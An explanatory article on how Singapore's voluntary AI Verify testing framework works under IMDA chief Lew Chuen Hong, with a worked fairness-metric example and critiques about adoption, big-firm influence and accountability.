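# Criticism and reception of Lew Chuen Hong's voluntary, testing-led AI governance

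## What Lew Chuen Hong promoted and how AI Verify works

Lew Chuen Hong, a former chief of Singapore's navy, ran the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) from June 2020 to the end of October 2025. IMDA is the government body that regulates and promotes the country's digital and media industries. In May 2022 it launched AI Verify, a framework and software toolkit that companies can use to test their own artificial intelligence systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. No law requires them to use it. Scholars, lawyers, policy analysts and companies have since argued about whether the tools are practical or mainly suit large firms, whether voluntary testing can hold anyone to account, and whether such tests can cope with the most advanced AI. Most of the criticism is aimed at AI Verify, IMDA or Singapore's policy, and does not mention Lew by name.

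Lew came to the job from outside the technology world. He studied biology at Stanford, led the navy from 2017, and joined IMDA as a deputy chief executive a month before he took over on 20 June 2020, according to *New Chief Executive appointed to Infocomm Media Development Authority* (2020), a notice from IMDA's parent ministry, MCI. He became head of the Personal Data Protection Commission the same day, according to PDPC's *New Commissioner for Personal Data Protection Commission* (2020). The commission oversees Singapore's data protection law and developed AI Verify jointly with IMDA. Ng Cher Pong succeeded Lew at IMDA on 1 November 2025. The announcement, MDDI's *New Chief Executive Appointments in the Infocomm Media Development Authority* (2025), credits Lew with "pioneering AI Governance" and with working with industry through the AI Verify Foundation, which now looks after the toolkit.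 *Chuen Hong Lew*, a profile from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), lists him as a non-resident fellow at the institute and a partner at the venture capital firm Granite Asia.

Singapore's voluntary approach predated Lew's tenure. According to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*, Singapore released its Model AI Governance Framework on 23 January 2019 and a second edition on 21 January 2020. Lew's predecessor, Tan Kiat How, guided its development. The framework advises private companies that deploy AI to make AI decisions explainable, transparent and fair, and to design AI systems that put human well-being first. It covers who in the company is responsible for the system, how involved people stay in its decisions, how staff manage data and models, and what customers are told about it. For instance, a company decides the level of human involvement based on how likely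 and how severe the harm would be.

The framework lacked a way to check any of this. Lai, Lim and colleagues (2024), lawyers at the Singapore firm Allen & Gledhill, note in *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)* that the framework presented testing as an example of good governance but came with no testing toolkit. AI Verify was meant to supply one.

### Lew's case for testing

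About six months into the post, Lew told the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) in an interview that he was an "innovative regulator" and that the phrase was not an oxymoron. He also said, "My aim is actually not to have enforcement outcomes." He was talking about data protection. Parliament had just required companies to report data breaches and had raised the penalties. Lew wanted the penalties to serve as a signal, and guides and worked cases to help companies avoid breaches. AI Verify also provides guidance, but it has no penalties of its own.

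Lew made the case for AI Verify on 19 July 2023, in a speech to privacy professionals. In *Opening remarks for PDPC Commissioner at IAPP Asia Privacy Forum*, Lew (2023) said that the job of regulators is to provide guardrails for trust, since only then can they address risks while leaving room for innovation. He thought data was less like oil, which is gone once burned, than like capital, which is worth more the faster it circulates. The economy would therefore suffer if the public were too wary to share data. As recent causes for alarm, he cited invented court cases in legal research, deepfakes in scams, and Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The European Union was preparing an AI Act, while Japan and Britain were working on guidance instead of what he called "hard regulations". He described Singapore's choice as a "balanced approach".

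Lew promoted testing as a way to make companies more open about how their models perform. He said the science of AI testing "still lags behind AI developments", and gave this as the reason for publishing AI Verify's code and setting up a foundation through which testers around the world could help develop the methods. IMDA had done both the month before. The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit subsidiary of IMDA, and its company members include Google and Microsoft. According to IMDA's launch announcement in Microsoft's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation*, the foundation aims to build a community that contributes testing code and standards, give that community neutral ground for collaboration, and spread the practice of testing.

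The same announcement goes a step further than Lew's speech. In IMDA's view, regulation can be effective only once the technical tools and standards for carrying it out are ready, and most of them were still under development. Singapore therefore did "not currently intend to implement general AI regulation", though IMDA presented its work on tools as groundwork for regulation later. Slides on Singapore's policy, published that December by the international standards committee ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2023), were blunter, calling hard rules "premature" and recommending a focus on voluntary adoption for now.

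The strength of this argument about sequence depends on whether voluntary use really produces the missing standards. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, describes the plan for producing them. Companies test their systems, IMDA gathers what they learn, industries work out what level of performance is acceptable for each kind of use, and the resulting benchmarks go to international standards bodies. Singapore's position in the world was also a motive. *AI Verify*, an explainer by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, observes that Singapore wants AI for its economy and is too small to dictate the world's rules, so compatibility with other countries' frameworks is more useful to it than a rulebook of its own.

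### From principles to a report

AI Verify has two parts. The testing framework is a document that lists what to check, and the toolkit is software that runs the tests and stores the answers.

The framework's 2022 pilot assessed eight principles: transparency, explainability, repeatability (whether others can reproduce a system's results), safety, robustness, fairness, accountability, and human agency and oversight. The framework later added security, data governance, and "inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being", for a total of eleven. Each principle has criteria, and each criterion specifies a step the company carries out and the kind of evidence it should produce. For explainability, one criterion is that the developer can show which factors drive the model's output, which the company meets by running software. Another is that the developer prefers models that people can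 interpret, which the company meets by documenting why it chose its model.

That second kind of evidence is a process check, which records whether the organisation followed a practice. All eleven principles have process checks. The organisation answers yes, no or not applicable, and "yes" means it holds documentary evidence.

Only fairness, explainability and robustness also have technical tests, in which software measures how the model behaves. The toolkit treats the model as a black box, feeding it data and examining the output. One explainability method uses Shapley values, a game theory technique for dividing a joint result among its contributors, to estimate how much each input, such as income or age, contributes to the predictions. To test robustness, the software alters the test data, for example by blurring images, and compares the model's accuracy before and after. To test fairness,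 it compares the model's predictions with the correct answers for each group. Much of the testing technology already existed, and IMDA packaged open-source testing libraries behind one interface, added the process checks and combined the results in a single report.

AI Verify runs entirely on the company's own premises, so neither the model nor the data has to leave, which matters to firms that regard both as trade secrets. MCI's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) justifies self-testing on the grounds that it lets companies protect their commercial interests and still have a common basis for declaring results. The company may then share the report with customers, business partners or regulators, or keep it private.

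AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) is a mock report on an imaginary firm whose model predicts whether loan applicants will default. The firm has completed 85 process checks, answering yes to 32 and no to 29 and marking 24 as not applicable. The report lists the practices the firm has not put in place and explains the risk of leaving each group of them undone. The firm can give its reasons, but some entries state only that the company "did not provide any reason". The report comes close to a verdict on robustness. It describes the fall in accuracy from 50% to 26% on the disturbed data as large and warns that the model may not be robust. It does not comment on the starting figure, although random guessing would get roughly 50% on a yes-or-no question. The explainability chart includes age, gender and race among the eight features that affect the prediction. The report advises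 the firm to consider sharing the factors with its stakeholders, or merging them into broader categories if disclosure would compromise confidential information.

The company has considerable control over what appears in its report. It can lay out the report page by page, and according to the AI Verify Foundation, that layout determines which tests and checks it needs to run. However, the sample report's summary page shows how many tests the user skipped, and only an unmodified report, generated by the toolkit in accordance with the framework, may carry the AI Verify name. AI Verify gives a company a way to back up its own claims, but official descriptions have consistently stated that it sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias.

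The original toolkit was also limited in what it could test. It handled supervised-learning models, which learn from examples with known answers, and mainly those, such as credit models, that sort cases into categories or predict a number from tables or images. IMDA stated that AI Verify "cannot test Generative AI/LLMs", meaning systems such as chatbots that produce text, images or other content, and the large language models behind many of them. ChatGPT appeared six months after the launch, so the gap was soon obvious. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* records that a revised framework extended the method to generative AI on 29 May 2025.

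### An invented hiring model

The fairness test shows most clearly what the software does and what it leaves to the company's judgement. In a hypothetical example, a company uses a model to pick job applicants for interview, and tests it on past applications from 100 suitable men, 100 suitable women and some unsuitable people of both sexes. The model selects 90 of the suitable men and 75 of the suitable women.

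The company supplies the model, the test data, the correct answers and a list of sensitive features, as AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Tests* sets out. Here the list contains only gender, so the test will not reveal whether the model also treats older applicants worse. The "correct answers" may also be unreliable. If "suitable" means "someone our managers hired in the past", the test measures how well the model agrees with those managers, even if they were prejudiced.

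Next the company chooses a measure of fairness. More than twenty exist, and no model can satisfy them all at once, so the toolkit includes a decision tree adapted from an earlier tool called Aequitas. The user decides whether fairness in this case means equal representation, avoiding wrong predictions or making correct ones; whose treatment matters most, for example qualified people who receive an opportunity; and whether the final decision depends heavily on the model. The AI Verify Foundation illustrates the tree with a similar hiring model. In its example, the user cares about correct predictions and qualified candidates, and a human makes the final decision. Those answers lead to "true positive rate parity", the difference between groups in the share of suitable people whom the model selects. For the invented company, the difference is 90% minus 75%, or 15 percentage points.

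The last question in the tree matters more than it appears to, because it determines whether the calculation divides by the number of people who are actually suitable or the number the model selected. Suppose the model also picks 30 unsuitable men and 25 unsuitable women.

| Invented figures | Men | Women | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suitable applicants selected | 90 of 100 | 75 of 100 | |
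| Unsuitable applicants selected | 30 | 25 | |
| Share of suitable applicants who are selected (true positive rate) | 90% | 75% | 15 points |
| Share of selected applicants who are suitable (positive predictive value) | 75% | 75% | 0 points |

The same model, tested on the same data, shows a gap of either 15 points or zero, depending on the measure used. The toolkit offers both measures, and both are defensible. A recruiter who wants to know whether a recommendation means the same thing for a man and a woman has reason to look at the measure that shows no gap, while a suitable woman whom the model passed over will care about the one that shows 15 points. The instructions have the user record reasons for each choice, so a careful reader who sees those reasons could at least question them.

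If the company chooses the first measure, the report would show that the model identifies suitable men more often than suitable women, by 15 percentage points, and that the ideal gap is close to zero. The sample report gives such gaps without a margin of error. With 100 people in each group, a conventional 95% interval would run from about 5 to 25 points. A reader also couldn't tell from the number why the gap exists.

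The company decides whether 15 points is too many. The pilot version had no thresholds because the technology and the methods for testing it were changing quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that IMDA meant to add thresholds for particular contexts as experience accumulated. According to the OECD post, "Businesses determine their own benchmarks". The template in the June 2023 sample report recommends no further action if the company considers a fairness gap "negligible and acceptable". Otherwise, it suggests looking for bias in the data, reviewing the model's settings or correcting its outputs afterwards.

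Later versions have left the choice of measure to the user. The second version of the toolkit, described in AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, still has technical tests for the same three principles and offers eight fairness measures, all of which compare error or accuracy rates between groups. There is a reasonable case for this flexibility, because a single limit for every use would be arbitrary. A gap that would be intolerable in hiring might matter little in a model that recommends films. But under the rules of the 2023 sample, two employers with the same 15-point gap could reach opposite conclusions, one retraining its model and the other changing nothing, and both could give their customers a genuine AI Verify report.

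## Is AI Verify practical and open, or does it favour large firms?

AI Verify is easier to adopt because each company chooses its own fairness measure and threshold, and much of the praise from its supporters is for its ease of use. *Verifying AI* (Lim and Chng, 2024) makes the favourable case in detail and also lists the obstacles the toolkit faced. Sun Sun Lim is an academic at Singapore Management University, and Gerry Chng works in cyber risk advisory at Deloitte.

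Free tools for measuring bias, including IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn, existed before AI Verify. Data scientists could use them, but risk managers had to do a lot of work first, so a company without a separate risk function relied on developers to check their own models. AI Verify is easier to install, and managers can follow its reports. Lim and Chng consider this crucial because a company can only build a proper governance structure if its staff share consistent tools and reports.

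They also like that the company's model and data never have to leave its premises. Outsiders can extend the toolkit by writing plug-ins. The AI Verify Foundation releases its code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to use and modify it. The foundation's membership charter lets members keep the rights to whatever they build with the code.

Some of the work may also be useful abroad. In 2023 IMDA released a "crosswalk" that matches items in AI Verify to those in the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. A second followed in 2025, for NIST's guidance on generative AI. The AI Verify Foundation says the mapping will make it easier for businesses that operate in both countries to meet their AI safety obligations in each. That should save a multinational bank some duplicated paperwork, but it does little for a company that sells only in Singapore.

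Companies have also praised AI Verify, but most of the praise comes from interested parties. IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say* collects endorsements from six companies in the tier that guides the Foundation's direction. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, commended Singapore for "creating practical resources". Kathy Baxter of Salesforce said that the Foundation's open-source nature would "create a level playing field for all". IBM said it supported the framework in its own AI governance platform. AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say* quotes companies in a lower tier. One of them, the software company Amdocs, plans to embed the toolkit in its services, and many of the others sell AI testing or governance. These companies may well know the toolkit's faults, but they are unlikely to mention them in an endorsement.

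### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

The Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the Foundation ran in 2025, is better evidence that testing is practical. Between March and May, 16 specialist testing firms examined generative AI applications from 17 organisations in 10 industries. About half of the participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places, including Britain, France and the United States.

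The AI Verify Foundation required each application to use at least one large language model or a similar model that handles other media, and to be live or intended to go live. The testers had to come from outside the organisation that built or deployed the application. They had to test the whole application, including the data and systems around the model, and to run technical tests instead of checking whether staff had followed procedures.

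Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, although seven were in beta or open only to a limited group. Softserve tested a tool that summarises medical reports for Changi General Hospital. PwC tested one that drafts client emails for wealth managers at Standard Chartered. Other testers examined a service that checks suspected scams, an assistant for anti-money-laundering work and a system that screens job candidates. Only five of the applications served customers or the public, and 12 of the 17 involved a person before the output took effect.

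Deciding what to test was difficult. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that most organisations were interested in three risks, which were inaccurate or unreliable answers, breaches of the rules for their particular use, and unsafe content. How much each risk mattered depended on the setting. For example, an invented fact could be dangerous in a medical summary but only a nuisance on a staff helpdesk.

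For this reason, testers rarely used ready-made test questions, except to check for unsafe content in applications open to outsiders. They mostly put together test data for each use. Many also simulated unusual situations or tried "red-teaming", which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Human reviewers are too slow to mark every answer, so many testers used a second language model as a judge, which needed careful design and checking against human judgement. The report also advises looking at the steps inside an application, since its final output may not show where an error began.

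Participants found human experts essential at every stage, from choosing tests to interpreting results. Shameek Kundu, the Foundation's executive director, told The Straits Times that the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust". *Singapore's global AI testing pilot shifts from models to real-world uses* (Damazo-Santos, 2025) reports that he also said the stakes are much higher in such applications than in chatbots and personal productivity tools.

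The pilot showed that outside specialists could test working products within about three months. It is weaker evidence about AI Verify, which companies use to test their own systems. The pilot's rules also left out process checks, a large part of AI Verify. The participants were volunteers, probably keener on testing and better prepared for it than the average company. And because the pilot had no comparison group of untested applications, it can't show how much safer testing made the products.

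IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation have since made the arrangement permanent. The Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which the OECD dates to 7 July 2025, continues to match companies with testers. The Foundation's named cases include a public chatbot from the supermarket operator FairPrice Group, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) at the property company CDL, and a recruitment tool from impress.ai. Galvez (2026) notes in *Singapore AI sandbox highlights shift toward deployment-level governance* that the projects included sensitive uses involving healthcare and minors.

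### How many companies use it

Lim and Chng thought wide adoption was essential to AI Verify's success, but in early 2024 they found little sign of it. They counted 14 active contributors to the toolkit's code on GitHub. The Foundation's website carried accounts from three users, IBM, Singapore Airlines and the recruitment software company X0PA, with few details of how they had used the toolkit or what they had changed after using it. One of the three had struggled to test a human resources chatbot because the toolkit did not support that kind of model. Lim and Chng also found the public guidance too diffuse for readers who ranged from programmers to risk managers. They recommended separate guidance for each group and a dedicated role for building the community of contributors.

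Lim and Chng were judging an early release, version 0.10, and much has changed since. The sandbox test of a recruitment tool is reasonable evidence of progress, because the tool is close to the kind of product the toolkit could not handle before, although a specialist firm, Asenion, worked on that test. The pilot also produced 17 case studies, compared with the three accounts available to Lim and Chng.

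The AI Verify Foundation's membership has roughly tripled. It started with seven premier members and more than 60 general members, according to PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future* (2023). By May 2025 it had nine premier members and more than 180 general members, according to IMDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Singapore*. The Foundation also reports that more than 250 people attended a meeting on testing standards in April 2026.

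Activity on the code is more modest. The Foundation offers a second free toolkit for generative AI, Project Moonshot, which runs standard tests and simulated attacks on applications built with language models. In February 2026, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, recorded 308 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 59 forks (copies made by other developers) for Moonshot, and developers were still updating the code. The service lists 35 contributors, but this includes everyone who has ever contributed, so it is not comparable with the original toolkit's 14 active contributors.

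These numbers fit an active project with a fairly small following among programmers. They are a poor guide to actual use, because a company can join the Foundation without testing anything, and it can run the software privately without any record on GitHub.

### The argument about large firms

Large firms could gain from this approach because they can better afford the testing, and because they help decide what the tests look like.

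AI Verify's software is free, but a company needs staff to prepare data for the fairness test, justify the choice of measure and gather documents for dozens of process checks. A bank already employs data scientists and compliance staff who do similar work, while a start-up with ten employees would have to take someone off product development.

The pilot's finding about human experts makes this worry more serious, since expertise is what a small firm is least likely to have to spare. In AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants asked for access to testing technology that was not limited to leading AI labs, big technology firms and "the largest enterprises". Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval, one of the testing firms, complained of "too much headache over the cost and complexity", particularly for those without deep expertise or large security budgets. He sells testing, so he has an interest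 in making it easier to buy, and his complaint was about testing technology in general. But he was speaking from experience, as his firm had just spent weeks doing this work.

Large organisations were also prominent from the start. IMDA says it consulted companies of different sizes when developing AI Verify, and its examples include the smaller firms UCARE.AI and X0PA. The others are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Meta, Microsoft, the banks DBS and Standard Chartered, Singapore Airlines, and the technology company NCS working with the Land Transport Authority. Being involved early gave these organisations practice and a chance to point out what did not suit them.

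Testing may help some start-ups more than large firms. A well-known bank can rely on its reputation, while an unknown supplier needs other evidence to show customers, which a test report might provide. When it joined the Foundation, one general member predicted that the Foundation's tools would lower the "time and cost of getting to market". Confirming that hope would require sales data from small suppliers.

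### Who steers the Foundation

The argument about influence is better supported, because the rules are public. Under the Foundation's charter, each premier member appoints one representative to a governing committee, which advises on strategy and sets the direction of product development. Only these representatives vote, not general members. The committee's meetings are confidential unless it decides otherwise.

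In May 2025 the nine premier members were AWS, Dell, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat, Salesforce, the testing firm Resaro and IMDA itself. Seven of the nine are large American technology companies, and IBM owns Red Hat. A meeting needs two-thirds of the representatives present, which is six, and a simple majority decides a vote. If the seven companies acted together, they could win any vote without IMDA or Resaro, and could also amend the charter, which takes two-thirds.

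Still, IMDA has the stronger legal position. AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* states that IMDA wholly owns the organisation, and the charter gives premier and general members none of the rights that company law gives a company's members. Much of the committee's role is to offer guidance, and the charter's stated goal is consensus. So the companies have a privileged say in what the Foundation builds, but IMDA could presumably overrule them if it were willing to fall out with its partners.

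Some members openly regard influence as a reason to join. BGA, which promotes engagement between regulators and business, says in its statement for the AI Verify Foundation that companies can use the Foundation to influence how AI, its testing and its regulation develop together. Resaro has a vote as a premier member. It also tested two applications in the pilot, where it called for formal accreditation of testers. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that Resaro was among the first five firms to receive that accreditation from the Foundation. All five had been testers in the pilot. They may simply have had the most relevant experience, but outsiders can't easily judge this because committee meetings are confidential.

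Scholars call the general danger regulatory capture, in which a powerful industry influences or undermines the authorities that oversee it. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways this can happen into 27 mechanisms and identifies 249 instances across 100 news articles. One example in its introduction somewhat resembles Singapore's arrangement. The European Union drafted a code of practice for general-purpose AI with industry participation, and the paper argues that each draft was weaker than the last until protections for human rights became optional. The cases in the introduction come from Europe and the United States, not Singapore. The paper describes its study as interpretive and does not try to measure how much capture occurs.

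Their work is useful here mainly as a guide to what evidence of capture would look like, such as a test that premier members blocked or a criterion that IMDA softened after they objected. A seat on the committee gives a company the opportunity to exert this kind of influence, but it does not prove that any company has done so. Votes in the Foundation also cannot explain why Singapore chose a voluntary approach, because it made that choice in 2019 and the Foundation dates from 2023. Companies did have other routes to influence by 2019. Leaders of Singapore companies sat on the government's advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data, though so did advocates of social and consumer interests, who have no reserved vote in the Foundation.

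The charge that AI Verify favours large firms is therefore mostly inferred from the cost of expertise, the list of early users and the voting rules. The inference is reasonable, but stronger on influence than on cost. Testing it properly would require figures on how many small firms start the process, how many finish, and how many hours it takes them.

### Help for small firms

IMDA can point out in reply that the toolkits are free, that start-ups belong to the Foundation alongside multinationals, and that a beginners' session for non-technical users in March 2025 drew nearly 100 people, including start-up founders. Small testing firms also pay no fee to apply for accreditation, according to The Edge Singapore.

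IMDA also offers small firms funded trials, but these are for adopting AI. In its GenAI Sandbox for SMEs, run with the government agency Enterprise Singapore, small and medium-sized firms choose from a list of ready-made generative AI products for marketing, sales and customer service, and can receive funding to try one for three months. This is separate from the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, where specialists test products.

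IMDA mainly offers guidance to firms that test on their own. Its Starter Kit gives free, step-by-step advice on testing applications built on language models. The 2025 draft covered the risks of made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to deliberate attack. Project Moonshot has a built-in workflow for following the kit and a web interface for people who don't write code, but someone still has to install the software from the command line and download the test data separately.

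A grant might help a furniture shop pay for a trial of a chatbot on its website. To find out whether the chatbot invents refund terms, the shop would have to write questions based on its own policy, run them and read the answers, or trust the supplier to have done so. The Starter Kit can explain how to do this, but an employee who knows the refund policy still has to find the time.

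## Can voluntary testing hold companies to account?

The accountability criticism is that AI Verify lets a company decide whether to use it, which tests to run and who sees the results, and imposes no penalty whatever the company decides.

The invented employer from earlier could have chosen not to test its hiring model. After testing it, the employer could keep the report private, or publish it and say that it considers a 15-point gap between men and women acceptable. A customer who reads the report might take its business elsewhere, but AI Verify gives the women whom the model passed over no right to see the result. Singapore's officials never claimed otherwise. According to their 2023 slides, *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance*, AI Verify is meant to demonstrate "organisations' own claims".

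### Detailed guidance without legal force

In *Governing intelligence* (2025), Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde of Singapore Management University call Singapore's approach "quasi-regulation", meaning that the government steers companies with non-binding guidance and codes. They accept that this has let AI develop quickly, but think the lack of strict mechanisms "raises questions about long-term accountability", particularly now that generative AI has added misinformation and new privacy problems. They think a more enforceable system could help to keep public trust.

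Allen and colleagues doubt that a general AI law is necessary or even desirable in every country, and they don't conclude that Singapore needs its own version of the EU's AI Act. They think binding rules on developing and deploying AI are probably the hardest kind of regulation to get right, partly because legislators struggle to define AI precisely. They also point out that people harmed by AI can already turn to the general law. Singapore has no product liability laws, but a claimant can sue for breach of contract or negligence, or rely on the Sale of Goods Act or the data protection act. These remedies help only people who know that an AI system has harmed them, and a job applicant who didn't get an interview usually doesn't know whether an AI system was the reason.

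Part of the disagreement comes from treating a detailed rule and a binding rule as the same thing. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for scoring national AI policies, with one criterion for how clearly a policy describes a practice and another for whether anyone can enforce it. An evaluator lists the official documents in force on a fixed date, scores them against 25 criteria, from 1 for an absent provision to 5 for a fully specified one, and cites the text behind each score. The paper also discusses how the method applies to Singapore, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the European Union.

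Prabhakar and colleagues would give Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework a 2 for legal force, and the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act a 5 each. These scores are illustrative, and they have not yet scored any country's full set of policies. They also caution that a 2 is not a judgment of quality, since Singapore's guidance can describe a practice more clearly than a broadly worded statute does. The example covers only documents written specifically for AI, so it leaves out the ordinary laws that defenders of Singapore's approach rely on. Passing an AI law does not guarantee penalties either. Japan's 2025 act lets the government request information and disclose that a company has not complied, but it contains no fines for private companies.

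In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for actual duties. None of the twenty jurisdictions, which include Singapore, Japan, Britain and the EU, hosts a developer of the most advanced models. In June and July 2026 the researchers read laws, guidance, strategies and bills in the original text and recorded each relevant provision separately, noting who had to act and whether it was binding. When a full search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts then checked the results for each jurisdiction.

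They found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. Only six are in binding law, and only two of those, one European and one South Korean, require the company that built a model to evaluate it. Of the 136 provisions, 90 allow self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party.

Schwab and colleagues group Singapore with India as countries that publish methods for testing AI without obliging anyone to use them. They credit Singapore for its methods, since AI Verify is one of very few government toolkits that name specific technical attacks to test for. But they write of Singapore's testing guidance as a whole, "None of it binds." The one firm commitment they found is the government's promise, in its 2023 national AI strategy, to test frontier models itself. Singapore's provisions on assessing large-scale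 risks, like those of some other jurisdictions, also don't require anyone to send the results to a named authority, so an organisation can keep a bad result to itself.

On this evidence, Singapore is fairly typical in having no binding duty to test, and stands out more for the detail of its tools. The study covers only general-purpose AI, so it leaves out most of the credit and hiring models for which IMDA originally built AI Verify. It also records what documents require, which may differ from what companies do. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Guidance from a financial regulator can work in a similar way, because a bank that disregards it can expect questions from its supervisor. Singapore's companies may feel some of the same pressure from IMDA, but showing this would require evidence about their behaviour.

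### Existing laws and fast new ones

The strongest defence of Singapore's approach is that AI Verify was never meant to enforce rules. In *Assurance as Infrastructure* (2026), Lim How Khang, who teaches law and computer science at Singapore Management University, describes testing as one layer of a system that also includes enforced laws and a parliament that can pass new ones quickly.

The lowest layer is existing law in areas such as data protection, cybersecurity and online safety, which applies whether or not a company uses AI. Lim gives examples of regulators enforcing it. The Personal Data Protection Commission imposed penalties totalling S$1 million in a case involving the healthcare group SingHealth. In July 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the financial regulator, imposed S$27.45 million in penalties on nine financial institutions. That September the authorities issued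 a directive to Meta over impersonation scams, and by early 2026 they had issued three more, to Meta, Apple and Google.

When existing law leaves a gap, parliament can pass a narrow law to fill it. In late 2024, parliament took about five weeks to pass a ban on deepfakes of election candidates, which applies only to election advertising. A 2025 law lets the police order banks to restrict a person's account if they have reason to believe the person is about to send money to a scammer.

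Lim argues that, with these laws in place, Singapore can keep most testing voluntary while regulators find out what works, before they decide what to require. Companies then get requirements they can test against instead of having to guess what a vague law means. Some companies already have to supply evidence of testing because a regulator or a contract requires it. Lim thinks voluntary guidance could become a requirement in practice for many more, as government buyers, insurers and large customers start asking for proof.

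The penalties are good evidence that Singapore punishes large institutions, but not that it punishes anyone for failing to test an AI system. The SingHealth case was about data protection, and Lim does not present the financial penalties as an AI case either. None of his examples involves a company penalised for skipping a test. They suggest that a company with an untested model runs a legal risk if the model causes harm covered by another law and a regulator finds out.

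That risk can still encourage testing. A hospital that could be fined for leaking patient records has a good reason to check whether its chatbot leaks them. The incentive is weaker when the harm is hard to notice, as with the hiring model, since no single applicant can see a 15-point gap between men and women. New legislation has the same weakness. Lim himself observes that Singapore's system moves fastest on the harms that citizens see most easily, such as scams and election deepfakes. Some harms are found only through testing, which Singapore has left optional for most companies.

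The case for learning first also depends on regulators using what they learn. In August 2026, more than seven years after Singapore published its first guidance, Lim reported that the country had no immediate plans for a general AI law, though it continued to monitor whether it needed one. Regulators may also learn least from the companies whose systems did badly, since those companies have the most reason to keep their results private. The published findings of the 2025 assurance pilot partly make up for this, but its participants were volunteers.

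Government purchasing looks like the most practical way to close the gap without a new law. Lim suggests that Singapore could move faster by building its own tools into how public bodies test and deploy AI. Japan already does something similar. Schwab and colleagues describe a 2026 guideline under which companies selling generative AI to the government must meet testing requirements, with checks before release and after any major update to the model. Such a rule applies only to companies that supply the government, but they must comply to keep their contracts.

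### A testing standard and accredited testers

IMDA and its partners have responded to the criticism mostly by making tests more consistent and more independent. In mid-2023, according to Allen and colleagues, Singapore's officials said that they had no plans for AI-specific regulation and wanted to learn from industry what kind might be needed. The slides from later that year, which called hard rules premature, also listed problems that IMDA would have to solve before it could sensibly require tests. For instance, model developers and research labs had most of the expertise, and testers had no standards for getting consistent results across models.

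Schwab and colleagues note that the government's 2024 framework for generative AI proposed a baseline set of required safety tests and, eventually, a way to accredit testers. The proposal did not bind companies. Since then, Singapore has made more progress on accrediting testers than on requiring tests.

In April 2026 IMDA and Enterprise Singapore proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). Ng Cher Pong, Lew's successor, told a meeting of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that standards were "quiet infrastructure". At present two testers can ask the same chatbot different questions and mark the answers differently, so customers have little basis for comparing the results. An agreed method would make it harder for a company to pick whichever test makes its product look best. Contracts or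 future laws could also refer to that method. But companies are normally free to ignore an international standard unless a law or contract requires it, and agreeing on how to run a test does not determine what result is good enough.

The AI Tester Accreditation Programme followed in October. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) names the first five accredited firms as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The AI Verify Foundation assesses each applicant's technical ability, operations and finances, and accreditation lasts one year. Ng stressed that accreditation covers particular kinds of test and does not mean a firm can examine every AI system. A hospital looking for a tester would therefore need to check which kinds of test a firm is accredited to run.

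A company can use AI Verify to test its own AI systems. An outside firm has less reason to overlook a fault, and accreditation gives the buyer some assurance that the firm is competent. Accreditation lasts only one year, which is useful because testing methods change quickly and the Foundation can decline to renew it for a firm whose work has fallen behind.

The programme helps businesses find a qualified tester but does not oblige them to hire one. If the invented employer did hire one, it would get a more credible measurement of its 15-point gap, but it could still ignore the report. The employer would presumably also be paying for the test, and even a competent tester has a reason to go easy on clients if it wants repeat business.

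The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk", to carry out adversarial testing, or red-teaming, and the EU's AI Office can investigate and impose fines. As Schwab and colleagues point out, though, developers do not have to bring in an outside tester. Singapore leaves testing voluntary and has concentrated on making outside testers available to companies that choose to use them.

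### What ministers have said about compulsion

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, whose ministry oversees IMDA, has said more than once that some requirements may have to become mandatory. On a panel on 20 February 2026 (*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, 2026), she compared AI to IKEA furniture. A family buying a couch can rely on the shop's promise that it has survived perhaps 25,000 jumps, and does not have to test it at home. She thought it unreasonable to expect AI users to impose safety conditions themselves.

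She concluded that policymakers need to work out which safety requirements should be compulsory and which are better left to industry. She raised insurance as one alternative. She also said that turning safety research into practical safeguards would very often mean standards, regulations and laws. But she warned that badly targeted rules could slow innovation and give citizens a false promise of protection. This is a serious objection to legislating before tests are reliable, because a compulsory test that misses the main danger could leave the public more trusting and no safer. It is a weaker objection to only requiring companies to disclose whether they have tested and what they found.

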